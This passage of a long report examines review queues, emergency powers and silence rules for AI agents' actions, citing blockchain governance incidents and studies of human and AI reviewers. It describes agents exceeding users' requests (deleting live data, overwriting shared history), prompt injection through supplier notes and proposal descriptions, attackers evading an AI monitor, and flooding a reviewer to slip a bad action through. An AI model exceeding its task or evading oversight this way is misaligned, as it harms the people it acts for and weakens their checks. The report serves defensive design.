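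The wait also prevented a second mistake. Proposal 63 won its vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on 6 October, before it could run. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) explains that the proposal would have made claims fail and broken several outside services that relied on them. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without causing these failures and took effect on 8 October, though Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* gives the date as Saturday, which was the 9th.

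People eventually returned 163,000 of the wrongly claimed COMP, another 130,000 went unclaimed, and about 200,000 remained outstanding. The final loss was well below the amount at risk, but mostly because of users' restraint.

Proposal 62 had also gone through review, a vote of 729,781 to none, and the timelock. Several community members had examined the code. Watchers had almost no chance of catching a bug this subtle, so the week-long process did not stop the faulty update and then delayed its repair. Compound's community afterward discussed better testing and simulation, and one member proposed a way to quickly reverse a flawed update by restoring code that people had already used and tested.

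### Stopping something and changing something

An emergency path lets some actions skip the normal delay. Its safety depends mainly on whether it can only stop things or can also change them. Misuse of a power to pause interrupts the service until somebody lifts the pause, while misuse of a power to change the code or move money may cause a permanent loss. A service can therefore allow an immediate pause and still apply the normal delay to the repair.

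A later version of Compound separates the two. ChainSecurity's *Compound Comet Audit* describes a "pause guardian" that can suspend a fixed list of functions, including deposits, withdrawals and transfers. The voting contract can also pause them, and has much wider powers. Claiming rewards is not on the list, so this pause would not have stopped the overpayments of 2021. A company should check that its own emergency powers cover the failures it fears.

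The least dangerous emergency power is probably the power to cancel pending actions and do nothing else. ENS, which assigns readable names to Ethereum addresses, gave its security council a contract that can only cancel actions waiting in the timelock. Making the council an ordinary proposer would have been simpler, but ENS rejected that option because thieves who took over the members' keys could then have proposed malicious changes. A cancel-only council can protect the treasury if somebody wins a vote by buying up tokens. It can also block legitimate decisions by voters and, unless the rules prevent it, a decision to abolish the council.

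A power to pause helps when the harm comes from code that is already running, as at Compound, where there was nothing in the queue to cancel. But a pause also stops honest users, who can't withdraw their own money and may be unable to repay loans on time. Elem and Talmon give the example of BNB Chain, whose operators halted the entire network during a $570 million theft in October 2022. The halt limited the theft but also suspended everyone else's transactions.

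Freezing a single account causes less disruption but is easier to get round. In November 2025, Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours. The thief could still authorise transfers through an address that wasn't frozen, and got away with 78.5% of the funds.

An emergency group can recover stolen property only if it has the power to make changes. After a theft in November 2025, an emergency group at StakeWise, a service for earning income on cryptocurrency, recovered $20.7 million by destroying the tokens in the thief's wallet and issuing replacements to an account under its community's control. The same power would let the group, or a thief who gained control of that power, take tokens from anyone. Thieves have targeted emergency routes before, as at the Beanstalk stablecoin project in 2022.

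A freeze can make this power less necessary by giving people time to decide. When thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025, the network's operators quickly froze $162 million of it. The network made the change to recover the frozen money only after a vote, in which 90.9% of the voting stake was in favour.

### How well emergency powers have worked

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency mechanism could have applied in 601 of them, and found 130 in which somebody used one. They could verify the timing and outcome of 52 interventions.

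| Who acted | Verified cases | Typical time to contain the incident | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or other community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The high success figure for voting in the last column doesn't show that voting works better. Success is scored for each case, and the five voting cases scored 100%, 100%, 100%, 73% and 66%. In two of them, including Cetus, somebody had frozen the money before the vote. The votes were mostly about recovering or redistributing money after the urgent phase had ended, as Elem and Talmon acknowledge.

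The paper calls the council the "sweet spot" between speed and restraint. This is plausible, but nine cases can't establish it. Councils and key holders faced different attacks, and the 52 cases are those with good records, so they may not resemble the other 78.

The difference in speed is easier to believe, because a vote takes longer to organise than a signature. Elem and Talmon also give a formula for weighing that speed against the danger of the power itself. The expected cost of an arrangement is:

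standing cost + the sum, over each kind of incident, of probability × (time to contain × damage per hour + disruption)

The standing cost is the trust a service loses because somebody holds the power, even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose an attack that costs $1 million an hour has a 5% chance of happening each year, and ignore disruption. If key holders respond in 30 minutes, the expected loss is $25,000 a year. It rises to $62,500 with a council that takes 75 minutes, and to $8.4 million with a seven-day vote, assuming the funds don't run out first. The council is the better choice than the key holders if its standing cost is more than $37,500 a year lower. Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can estimate the standing cost or the disruption with much confidence, so the formula is more useful for structuring a discussion than for producing an answer.

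Narrow interventions did at least as well as broad ones. Those aimed at one account or function had a median success of 25.8% and took 90 minutes, while those that stopped a whole service or network had a median of 10.0% and took 114 minutes. Worryingly, half of the broad interventions achieved 10% success or less, presumably because most of the money had already gone.

The theft at Drift took about 12 minutes, so key holders acting at their typical speed would have been too late. At Compound the overpayments continued for days, and a 30-minute pause could have prevented many of them. A delay gives people time to act before a dangerous change takes effect. Once harm has begun, they can still limit it with a pause if it unfolds slowly enough for them to respond. For losses too fast for people to stop, Elem and Talmon point to software on the Linea network that simulates each transaction and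 drops any that would break a rule the service has set. A fixed daily limit on the accounts agent's payments would be a simple equivalent.

### Expiry and later review

Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. Elem and Talmon cite the state of emergency that Israel has renewed repeatedly since 1948, partly because other laws came to depend on it. If the power has an expiry date, somebody has to justify renewing it. StakeWise's team went further. After using its emergency power, it started a vote to give that power up.

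But a power can also expire too soon. Balancer, an exchange on Ethereum, let its team pause new trading pools only for a fixed period, so that users would eventually not have to trust the team. When a thief exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team contained the loss in the newer pools by pausing them, but it could no longer pause the older ones, so the theft from them continued. Elem and Talmon suggest linking expiry to evidence of safety, such as a long period in which outside researchers find no critical bug. This protects against an early expiry, though whoever judges the evidence could keep postponing the date.

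ENS gives its council's power a fixed term that the council can't extend itself. Anyone could revoke the original power after two years. When ENS later proposed renewing it, it explained that the threat had not changed and designed the new contract so that only a successful token-holder vote could extend the term.

A vote may be a weaker check than it seems. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) examined organisations that token-holders run by voting, usually through delegates. Across 52 of them, the largest delegate held a median of 42% of the delegated votes. In about two-thirds of the organisations whose minimum turnout could be determined, one delegate could meet it alone. They stress that this doesn't prove anyone has captured these organisations. Still, if the largest delegate also sits on the emergency council, a vote to renew the council may in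 effect be the council's own decision.

Later review works best if people agree on the standard beforehand. Elem and Talmon recommended that, before any incident, Gnosis, another blockchain community, publish thresholds for intervening, based on factors such as the type of attack and the share of funds affected. Reviewers can then compare the decision with the published rule. Without one, they are likely to judge the decision by its outcome, which penalises a sensible pause that proved unnecessary.

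The company could apply all this to the accounts agent with three powers:

| Emergency power | Who holds it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a held action | Any member of the finance team | A new proposal must wait the full delay again |
| Suspend the agent's payments, to one supplier or all | The manager on duty | Lapses after three days unless a second manager confirms it |
| Release a held action early | Two directors together | Listed types of payment only, never deletions; an auditor reviews each use within a week |

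Early release needs the most protection because it removes the delay from an action that may be wrong. Some payments will justify it, such as one that must arrive today to keep the company's insurance in force. The directors should confirm the deadline with the insurer themselves, since a fraudster may have invented it. The agent can ask for a suspension or describe its own proposal as urgent, but neither should shorten the delay. If early releases become common for one type of payment, its normal delay is probably too long, and the company should shorten it through the queue.

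## Who reviews the queue and how much they catch

In the model for choosing a delay, a faster reviewer saved the company far more than a better-chosen delay. So far, the finance manager has done most of the reviewing for the accounts agent. The reviewer could instead be the person who gave the agent its task, a duty officer, the people an action affects, a council or another AI model. These reviewers know different things, and recent experiments found large differences in how many dangerous actions they stop.

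### Five possible reviewers

| Reviewer | What it knows | What it wants | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who set the task | What the instruction meant | The task finished, usually soon | While working with the agent, but perhaps not a week later |
| A duty officer | The company's rules and the rest of the queue, but little about this task | No incident on their shift | During the hours the company staffs |
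| The people an action affects | Facts about themselves that the company lacks | Whatever suits them | Only after somebody notifies them |
| A council with a veto | The service as a whole | To protect the service, and sometimes its own position | Once enough members respond, often after an hour or more |
| Another AI model | Whatever the queue gives it | Nothing of its own, ideally; it applies its training and instructions | At any hour, within seconds |

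Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that the user should be the reviewer, because instructions leave things out and no model can supply information that only the user has. They add that text that misleads an agent may also mislead a model that checks the agent. Of the 21 agent products they surveyed, 15 ask users to approve actions as they come up.

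The argument is strongest for questions about intent. If the finance manager tells the agent to clear out old customers, only she knows whether "old" means two years or seven, but she may not know what the agent's command will do. Crane knew what he wanted from his coding agent but didn't know that its token could delete a volume. Wang and colleagues also treat the popularity of approval prompts as evidence that the prompts are reliable. This is less convincing, because they describe the people who answer the prompts as "OK-button machines".

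A duty officer has less reason to hurry than the user, because the officer doesn't share the user's deadline and gains nothing from the deletion. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that with three hours left to deliver, he wasn't going to read anything. But the officer needs a quick way to ask the finance manager what she meant.

The people an action affects are often the best source for a single fact. For example, a supplier knows whether it changed its bank, but it is a much less reliable source on whether it committed fraud. The same applies to a user whom the agent accuses of wrongdoing.

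A council is slow to gather, so it suits rare, high-stakes decisions. Its members can still make the same mistake, as two did at Drift.

### How an AI reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI reviewer for the company's coding agent. Before a potentially harmful action runs, a second model checks it against the user's request and more than twenty rules about what to block. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's exact commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier commands, where an attacker could plant instructions.

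The review has two stages. A quick check, set to block when in doubt, flags 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower check then reconsiders the flagged actions, which reduces the share blocked to 0.4%. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The slower check also clears some actions it should block. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up a code change does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The accounts agent's reviewer could make the same mistake if the finance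 manager asked the agent to "sort out the old customer files".

Hiding the results of earlier commands from the reviewer makes payments harder to check. A reviewer that never sees the supplier's email can't notice that it came from the wrong address. The queue's software could look up the supplier's recorded bank details and show the reviewer whether they match those in the payment, without passing on the email's text.

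### 1,053 people and one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this reviewer with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

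Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The AI reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked six that it had allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | AI reviewer stopped it | AI reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
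| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

At least one of the two reviewers stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a human reviewer to the AI reviewer raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. People stopped 15% of the commands that the AI reviewer also stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the AI reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people too, so the two reviewers gave less protection than two independent checks would have.

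Human testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who saw that many prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. It also can't explain why testers stopped so few dangerous commands at the start.

These testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. But its figures from real use suggest that ordinary users rarely object to individual actions. They reject only 3% of requests to run one, compared with 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. Users often reject a plan just because they want to change it, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the gap suggests that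 the same people engage much more when the agent asks rarely and about the whole task.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this. A model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both percentages would presumably be much lower across all sessions, since these had all been flagged.

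Attackers who studied the AI reviewer could sometimes get past it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a different test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models succeeded with the reviewer in place. This is weaker evidence for the reviewer, because fewer than one in a thousand attempts on those models succeeded without it.

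For the accounts agent, these results support running an AI check on every held action and asking a person about far fewer of them. Human review may be more useful here than it was in the tests, because the finance manager would see only a handful of unusual actions, whereas the testers were answering a stream of prompts that were nearly all harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

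### When more review catches less

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires as a guard sends more requests. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the guard sent everything to the reviewer. When it sent 64% of the actions, only 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the guard allowed some of them without review.

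This result follows from the assumed curve, which Turan didn't fit to data from real people. Anthropic's test results support the curve's downward slope but not its starting point, since testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. The best number of requests for a real reviewer is therefore unknown.

In the model, an attacker can also bury one bad action among harmless ones to try to get it approved. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gave the bad one a 40% chance of approval. When it referred 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. A fraudster could produce this effect without access to the queue by sending the accounts agent 60 small invoices on the same morning. The company could limit how many of the agent's actions go to a reviewer each day, hold the rest, and investigate any sudden rise.

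Reviewers also disagree about what is risky. Turan had an AI model judge the same 125 actions in three reviewer roles. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real people may agree more or less than these roles, but at a company with several duty officers, the outcome will probably depend partly on who is working.

### What the reviewer sees

An action's danger may come from earlier steps, as in Cordon's example of the secret key. Suppose the finance manager asks the accounts agent to send only summary totals to the external auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the reviewer has to compare the file's contents with the manager's instruction.

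Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used cases like this to test four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They recruited 80 volunteers, 20 per screen, and asked each to make 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
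| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. It also explains in one place that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. Each claim links to the recorded events that support it. The facts come from software that records what the agent does, not from the agent's own account.

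Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals of harmful requests were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. They fell another 8.3 points when the same facts were better organised. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that better organisation reduced approvals by 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Better organisation may have made no difference to approvals, but it did appear to save about five seconds a decision compared with the log.

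The organised screen took twice as long as the short description. The extra time matters to a developer who faces hundreds of prompts, but it hardly matters in a holding queue, where ten decisions at 33 seconds each take under six minutes. The company should give the finance manager the full evidence even if organising it turns out to add little.

People still approved seven of 30 harmful requests when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, whether they used the log or the organised screen. The experiment also assumed that the statement of the effect was correct. In a separate test, the software behind that statement recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer who trusts a confident but wrong statement might do worse than one who has to read the log, but nobody has tested this here yet.

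When the software also blocked any action that it classified as harmful or couldn't assess, one agent completed six harmful actions in 120 attempts instead of 52. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person with the missing evidence marked. That seems a better use of the finance manager's attention than asking her to confirm decisions the software can already make.

### Proposals that did something else

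People who vote on proposals for blockchain services have days to decide but see mainly a description. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,190 proposals that token-holders' organisations on Ethereum had carried out. The researchers used software to simulate what each proposal's payload would do and compare the result with its description. The software could simulate 89.3% of the proposals, and it flagged 671 as mismatched. The researchers checked these by hand, confirmed 544 as mismatches and left 127 as ambiguous.

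Of the confirmed cases, 69 were judged malicious. At Fei, a finance service, a proposal was described as a swap of 34,038 tokens for 94,000 of another currency, much like a trade voters had approved before. Its payload instead changed who controlled the service's code. A proposal at Pepe Cash named a marketing wallet and an exact amount, but its payload sent about three times as many tokens to the proposer's address. At Aggregated Finance, the entire description was the letter "a", and the payload transferred 90 ether, Ethereum's currency.

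The other 475 cases were irresponsible but not apparently malicious. Administrators described a proposal in a word or two, or called it an "update" without mentioning that it moved money or changed who was in charge. These proposals rarely caused immediate losses, but voters got used to vague descriptions, which made malicious proposals less conspicuous.

The study covered only proposals that had passed and been executed, so the number of bad proposals that voters rejected is unknown and the counts don't give a catch rate. Some of the organisations were also small or used mainly for testing. But the cases show that several days of open voting, often followed by a timelock, don't ensure that anyone compares the payload with its description.

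An AI model can make that comparison, but its success depends heavily on the question it is asked. Cai and colleagues tested eight models on 144 proposals. When asked whether a proposal did anything harmful or hidden that its description left out, GPT-4o found 46.6% of the mismatches and Claude Fable 5 found 35.1%. When asked to go through the payload's actions one by one and quote the words in the description that justified each, they found 83.0% and 85.7%. All eight models found more mismatches this way.

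The final version also required the description to support dangerous actions explicitly. Mentioning "updating responsibilities" was not enough to justify a change of owner, and the description of a transfer had to state the amount or recipient. On a larger set of 3,864 proposals, it found 98.3% of the mismatches, and about one in five of its alarms was false.

A determined proposer can still get past the check. When another AI model rewrote malicious descriptions knowing how the check worked, about 20% of its attempts got through, or about 30% when it had the check's exact instructions. Without protection, a command hidden in the description and addressed to the checking model reversed its verdict in up to 60% of cases. Marking the description as untrusted text cut this to 4%.

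The accounts agent writes its own descriptions, so its queue needs the same check. The software could list each effect of the payload next to the part of the agent's description that covers it, and put any effects the description leaves out at the top, where the finance manager would see them first. For the deletion, the list might show that the command also removes the backups, which the agent didn't mention.

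### Rules written in advance

People might do better if they decided calmly beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

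The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight routine actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group with its own rules stopped the smallest share of excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group with the AI filter. Only the difference from the group that decided everything was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. A person had approved 133 of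 the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group.

The AI filter picked out every excessive action, but people still approved 46% of them. The AI reviewer in Claude Code blocks a suspicious action, whereas a reviewer that just asks the user about it can stop the action only if the user rejects it.

Participants had no real money or messages at stake, and some of the excessive actions were fairly reasonable, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone let the agent do. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after the initial random assignment, so the groups may not be fully comparable. All three groups reported feeling in control, which suggests that a company shouldn't judge its queue by asking reviewers if they are comfortable with it.

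The company can avoid this problem by writing rules that allow or forbid an action outright, such as "never" for payroll. In the experiment, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information, though none of the required actions involved it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

Practitioners' reports of their own habits are consistent with these findings. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey, in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The respondents were volunteers describing themselves, and Anthropic's testers suggest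 that people may overestimate how careful they are.

The survey supports holding only actions with serious consequences, since people say they examine those requests. It also recommends telling reviewers whether an action can be undone and how. A reviewer of the accounts agent's deletion should see "restorable until 9 December" beside the command. Because people often approve out of habit or haste, the queue should still require approval after ten approvals in a row.

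### From instant prompts to a slower queue

Most of these experiments tested people who had to answer on the spot, and the votes involved large groups in which each person had little responsibility. Nobody in either had a week to review a single deletion requested by an agent. Some of the findings should still apply to holding queues.

Reviewers who can't see what a payload does will miss its hidden effects however long they have, as happened in the blockchain votes. Giving reviewers more evidence should therefore help in a slow queue, probably more than it did in the experiment, because they have time to use it. The AI reviewer's catch rate shouldn't depend on the delay, but it may depend on the kind of action, since a model that recognises dangerous shell commands may not recognise forged invoices.

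The effect of fatigue is harder to predict. A finance manager with five held actions a day never reaches the fiftieth prompt of a session, so she may avoid the fall that Anthropic measured. She also has time to phone the supplier, but she may have forgotten why she set the task. An experiment could give some reviewers an immediate prompt and others a two-day window for the same actions, then compare how many errors each group catches.

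Psychologists have found that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) link these misses to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Half of the requests in the approval-screen experiment were harmful, so reviewers of a real queue, where almost every request is harmless, may do considerably worse than the volunteers did.

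Extra time may not solve this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Later evidence on pairs is mixed. Spotting a shape in a picture differs from reading a payload, so these results don't predict how a queue will perform, but they are a reason to test it.

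### Planting test items

Airports face the same problem, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many use software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener right after they decide that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images on average. At many airports, a screener who catches fewer than a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

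A company can do the same with its queue by adding held actions that contain a deliberate error, such as a payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier's records. Reviewers should know that tests occur but not which items are tests. Planted actions must be harmless if approved. The release program can block anything on a secret list of test identifiers, and the payload can also point to a company-owned dummy account in case the list fails. The company should also record how often each reviewer refuses genuine actions, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every test.

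How many tests the company needs depends on what it wants to know. To estimate a catch rate of about p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly this many:

n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / d²

If the rate is around 80% and a margin of ten percentage points is acceptable, n is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01, or about 62. At one planted item a week, that takes over a year. Coarser questions need fewer:

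| What the company wants to know | Planted items needed |
|---|---|
| Is the reviewer missing nearly everything? | 5 |
| Is the catch rate above 80%? | 14, with every one caught |
| Is the catch rate above 90%? | 29, with every one caught |
| What is the rate, to within 10 points? | About 62 |
| What is the rate, to within 5 points? | About 246 |

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has less than a 1% chance of catching at most one of five, while one who performs like Anthropic's testers has an 86% chance. Five tests can therefore expose a very weak reviewer within weeks. The number 14 is used because a reviewer with an 80% catch rate would catch 14 in a row only 4% of the time. A single miss doesn't prove the reviewer is poor, since even one who catches 90% will usually miss at least one of 14.

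The results apply only to errors like the planted ones. Screeners rated 34% of the airport's test images as artificial-looking or unrealistic, for example because the gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. If the accounts agent's test payments all use the same fake supplier, the finance manager will soon learn to spot the supplier instead of the fraud. The company should base its planted errors on real mistakes and past frauds, and test deletions separately from payments.

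Planted items may also make reviewers better at the job. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to search for a letter that appeared in only 10% of images. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra images containing the letter and gave feedback on them. Later experiments suggested that the extra images worked by making targets seem more common. They mainly helped people find the kind of target that appeared most often in the extra images, which is another reason to vary planted items.

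For a veto window, the company should also record when somebody cancels each item, to estimate λ, the hourly rate at which a watcher catches errors. Suppose it plants 20 bad actions, each with a 48-hour window. Reviewers cancel 12 of them after 15 hours on average and miss the other eight. The items spent 12 × 15 + 8 × 48 = 564 hours in the queue, so λ is 12/564, or about 0.02 an hour, which means a watcher takes an estimated 47 hours on average to catch an error. Averaging only the 12 successes would give 15 hours, and the company would set its delay much too short.

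## What happens when nobody reviews the queue

If no reviewer answers a held action, the queue's silence rule determines what happens to it. A company usually picks this rule once, while setting up the software, and may not notice how many outcomes it later determines.

### Five silence rules

| Silence rule | The error it makes | When that error is the cheaper one |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | Blocks a good action | A mistake would cost far more than a postponement |
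| Run the action | Lets a bad action through | A mistake would be small, and missing the action would cost more |
| Pass it to another reviewer | Asks somebody who knows less about it or is also away | A second person is on duty and can find out the facts |
| Keep waiting | Leaves the action undecided while the facts change | Waiting costs almost nothing, and the queue rechecks the facts at release |
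| Do a smaller, reversible action | Does some harm if the proposal is wrong, and too little if it is right | Harm grows by the hour, and somebody can easily undo the smaller step |

The company can compare refusing with running by using p and L from the delay model, the chance that an action is wrong and the loss if a wrong one runs. It also needs B, the benefit it loses by refusing a good action. Running an unanswered action costs p·L on average and refusing it costs (1 − p)·B, so refusing is cheaper when:

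p·L > (1 − p)·B

The deletion of the old customer records had a 2% chance of being a £300,000 mistake, so running it without review has an expected cost of £6,000. Refusing it is clearly better, because if the agent proposes it again a month later, the extra storage costs only about £144.

If nobody reviews a £40 payment, whether to run or refuse it depends on why the queue held it. Suppose a late payment costs the company £5. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, running it costs an expected 4p and refusing it costs about £5. If the supplier's bank details changed last night and the chance of fraud is one in five, running it costs an expected £8 and refusing it £4.

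Refusing the supplier freeze gets more expensive with time. Using the earlier figures, there is a 30% chance that the supplier is honest, and a mistaken freeze would do £5,000 of harm, so freezing has an expected cost of £1,500. Leaving payments open has an expected cost of £700 an hour, so refusing becomes more expensive than freezing after a little over two hours.

The right value of p is the chance of error among actions that nobody answers. This may be higher than the average for all actions, because a fraudster who knows that actions run when nobody answers will submit them while the reviewers are away.

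Passing an unreviewed action to another reviewer only postpones the choice of what to do with it. If two reviewers each miss 20% of requests independently, both will miss the same request 4% of the time, and in a holiday week they may both be away. The queue still needs a final rule for those cases.

A smaller action isn't always available, and repeating one can add up to a large effect. Hiding the customer records is a smaller step than deleting them, as long as hiding them doesn't also schedule their deletion. A three-day freeze that the agent can renew by itself could last for months, so a person should approve each renewal.

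### How HiveMQ and Amazon handle silence

HiveMQ sells software that connects factory equipment and lets users build agents that act on the data. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes three "lanes" for an agent's actions. Autonomous actions run immediately, and all of a new agent's actions are autonomous by default. Supervised actions wait for a reviewer. If nobody replies in time, the agent runs the action, skips it for the current cycle or cancels it, depending on what the user selected. Controlled actions, such as deleting records or writing to customers, need a person's explicit approval.

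The last two lanes, supervised and controlled, differ in what happens when nobody answers an approval request. When a customer attaches a request to an action, the action is supervised if the timeout setting is "continue" and controlled if it is "reject". By default, the action continues after five minutes. HiveMQ states that controlled actions never run without approval, but it also tells customers to set "reject" for them. A customer should therefore test the controlled lane by proposing a harmless action and leaving the request unanswered.

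For hours when nobody is at work, HiveMQ suggests alerting somebody on call, running the agent only in staffed hours, or using a short timeout after which the action runs. It limits the timeout to actions where an unapproved run is tolerable, but elsewhere in the same guidance it offers the timeout for controlled actions without that limit. For the accounts agent's deletion, the timeout would replace an approval gate with a veto window of a few minutes when nobody is at work to use it.

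Rejecting a request because nobody reviewed it can also be dangerous. In one of HiveMQ's sample configurations, an agent asks to stop a production line because a measurement has failed its quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. The sample marks both stopping the line and continuing production as high risk. A smaller action, such as setting the suspect products aside, might be a better default.

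If a request goes unanswered and no second reviewer or manager takes it over, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a safe default, typically blocking the operation. It lists approval steps with no timeout among common mistakes because they can stall the agent indefinitely. The queue should store the held action so that the agent can finish or do other work instead of waiting. On one of Amazon's services for running agents, a program that stops everything until a reviewer replies can lose its session after 15 minutes.

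### Sixty actions a day and one reviewer

Suppose the company holds 60 of its agents' actions each working day. One reviewer has eight hours and spends ten minutes on each action, so she can read 48. She never reaches the other 12, and in the long run the silence rule decides this share:

1 − 48/60 = 20%

A longer window doesn't change the share of actions that expire. With a window of two working days, the backlog grows by 12 actions a day for eight working days, until it reaches 96, or two days' reading. After that, if she reads the oldest first, she opens each action just before it would expire, and 12 a day still expire. A five-day window delays this until the twentieth working day, so the queue could look healthy for nearly a month. With no time limit, 3,000 actions would be waiting after a year of 250 working days, and reading them would take her more than 12 weeks.

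If 1% of the held actions are wrong, a rule that runs the unread ones lets a bad action through about once every eight working days. A rule that refuses them blocks about 12 good actions every day. Both problems get worse if the agents work at weekends and the reviewer doesn't. The agents would then propose 420 actions a week and she would review 240, so the other 43% would be run or refused by default.

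The reviewer could get through all 60 requests by spending eight minutes on each. But reviewers already miss more problems as requests mount up, and one who is rushing to clear a list may spend even less than eight minutes. The company's records would then show 60 decisions and no timeouts, which would hide the overload.

The order in which the reviewer reads actions also matters. If the queue puts the actions that could do the most harm first, the ones she never reaches will be those that could do the least. The queue should base this ranking on the payload, since an agent's own label of "urgent" is weak evidence.

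### A window that closes on Sunday

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss an action if the window closes while she is away. Suppose the office is open from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, and the accounts agent proposes an action at 6 p.m. on Friday 6 November.

| Length of the window | When it closes | Hours with a reviewer at work |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours by the clock | Sunday 8 November, 6 p.m. | 0 |
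| 16 staffed hours | Tuesday 10 November, 5 p.m. | 16 |
| 48 staffed hours | Monday 16 November, 5 p.m. | 48 |

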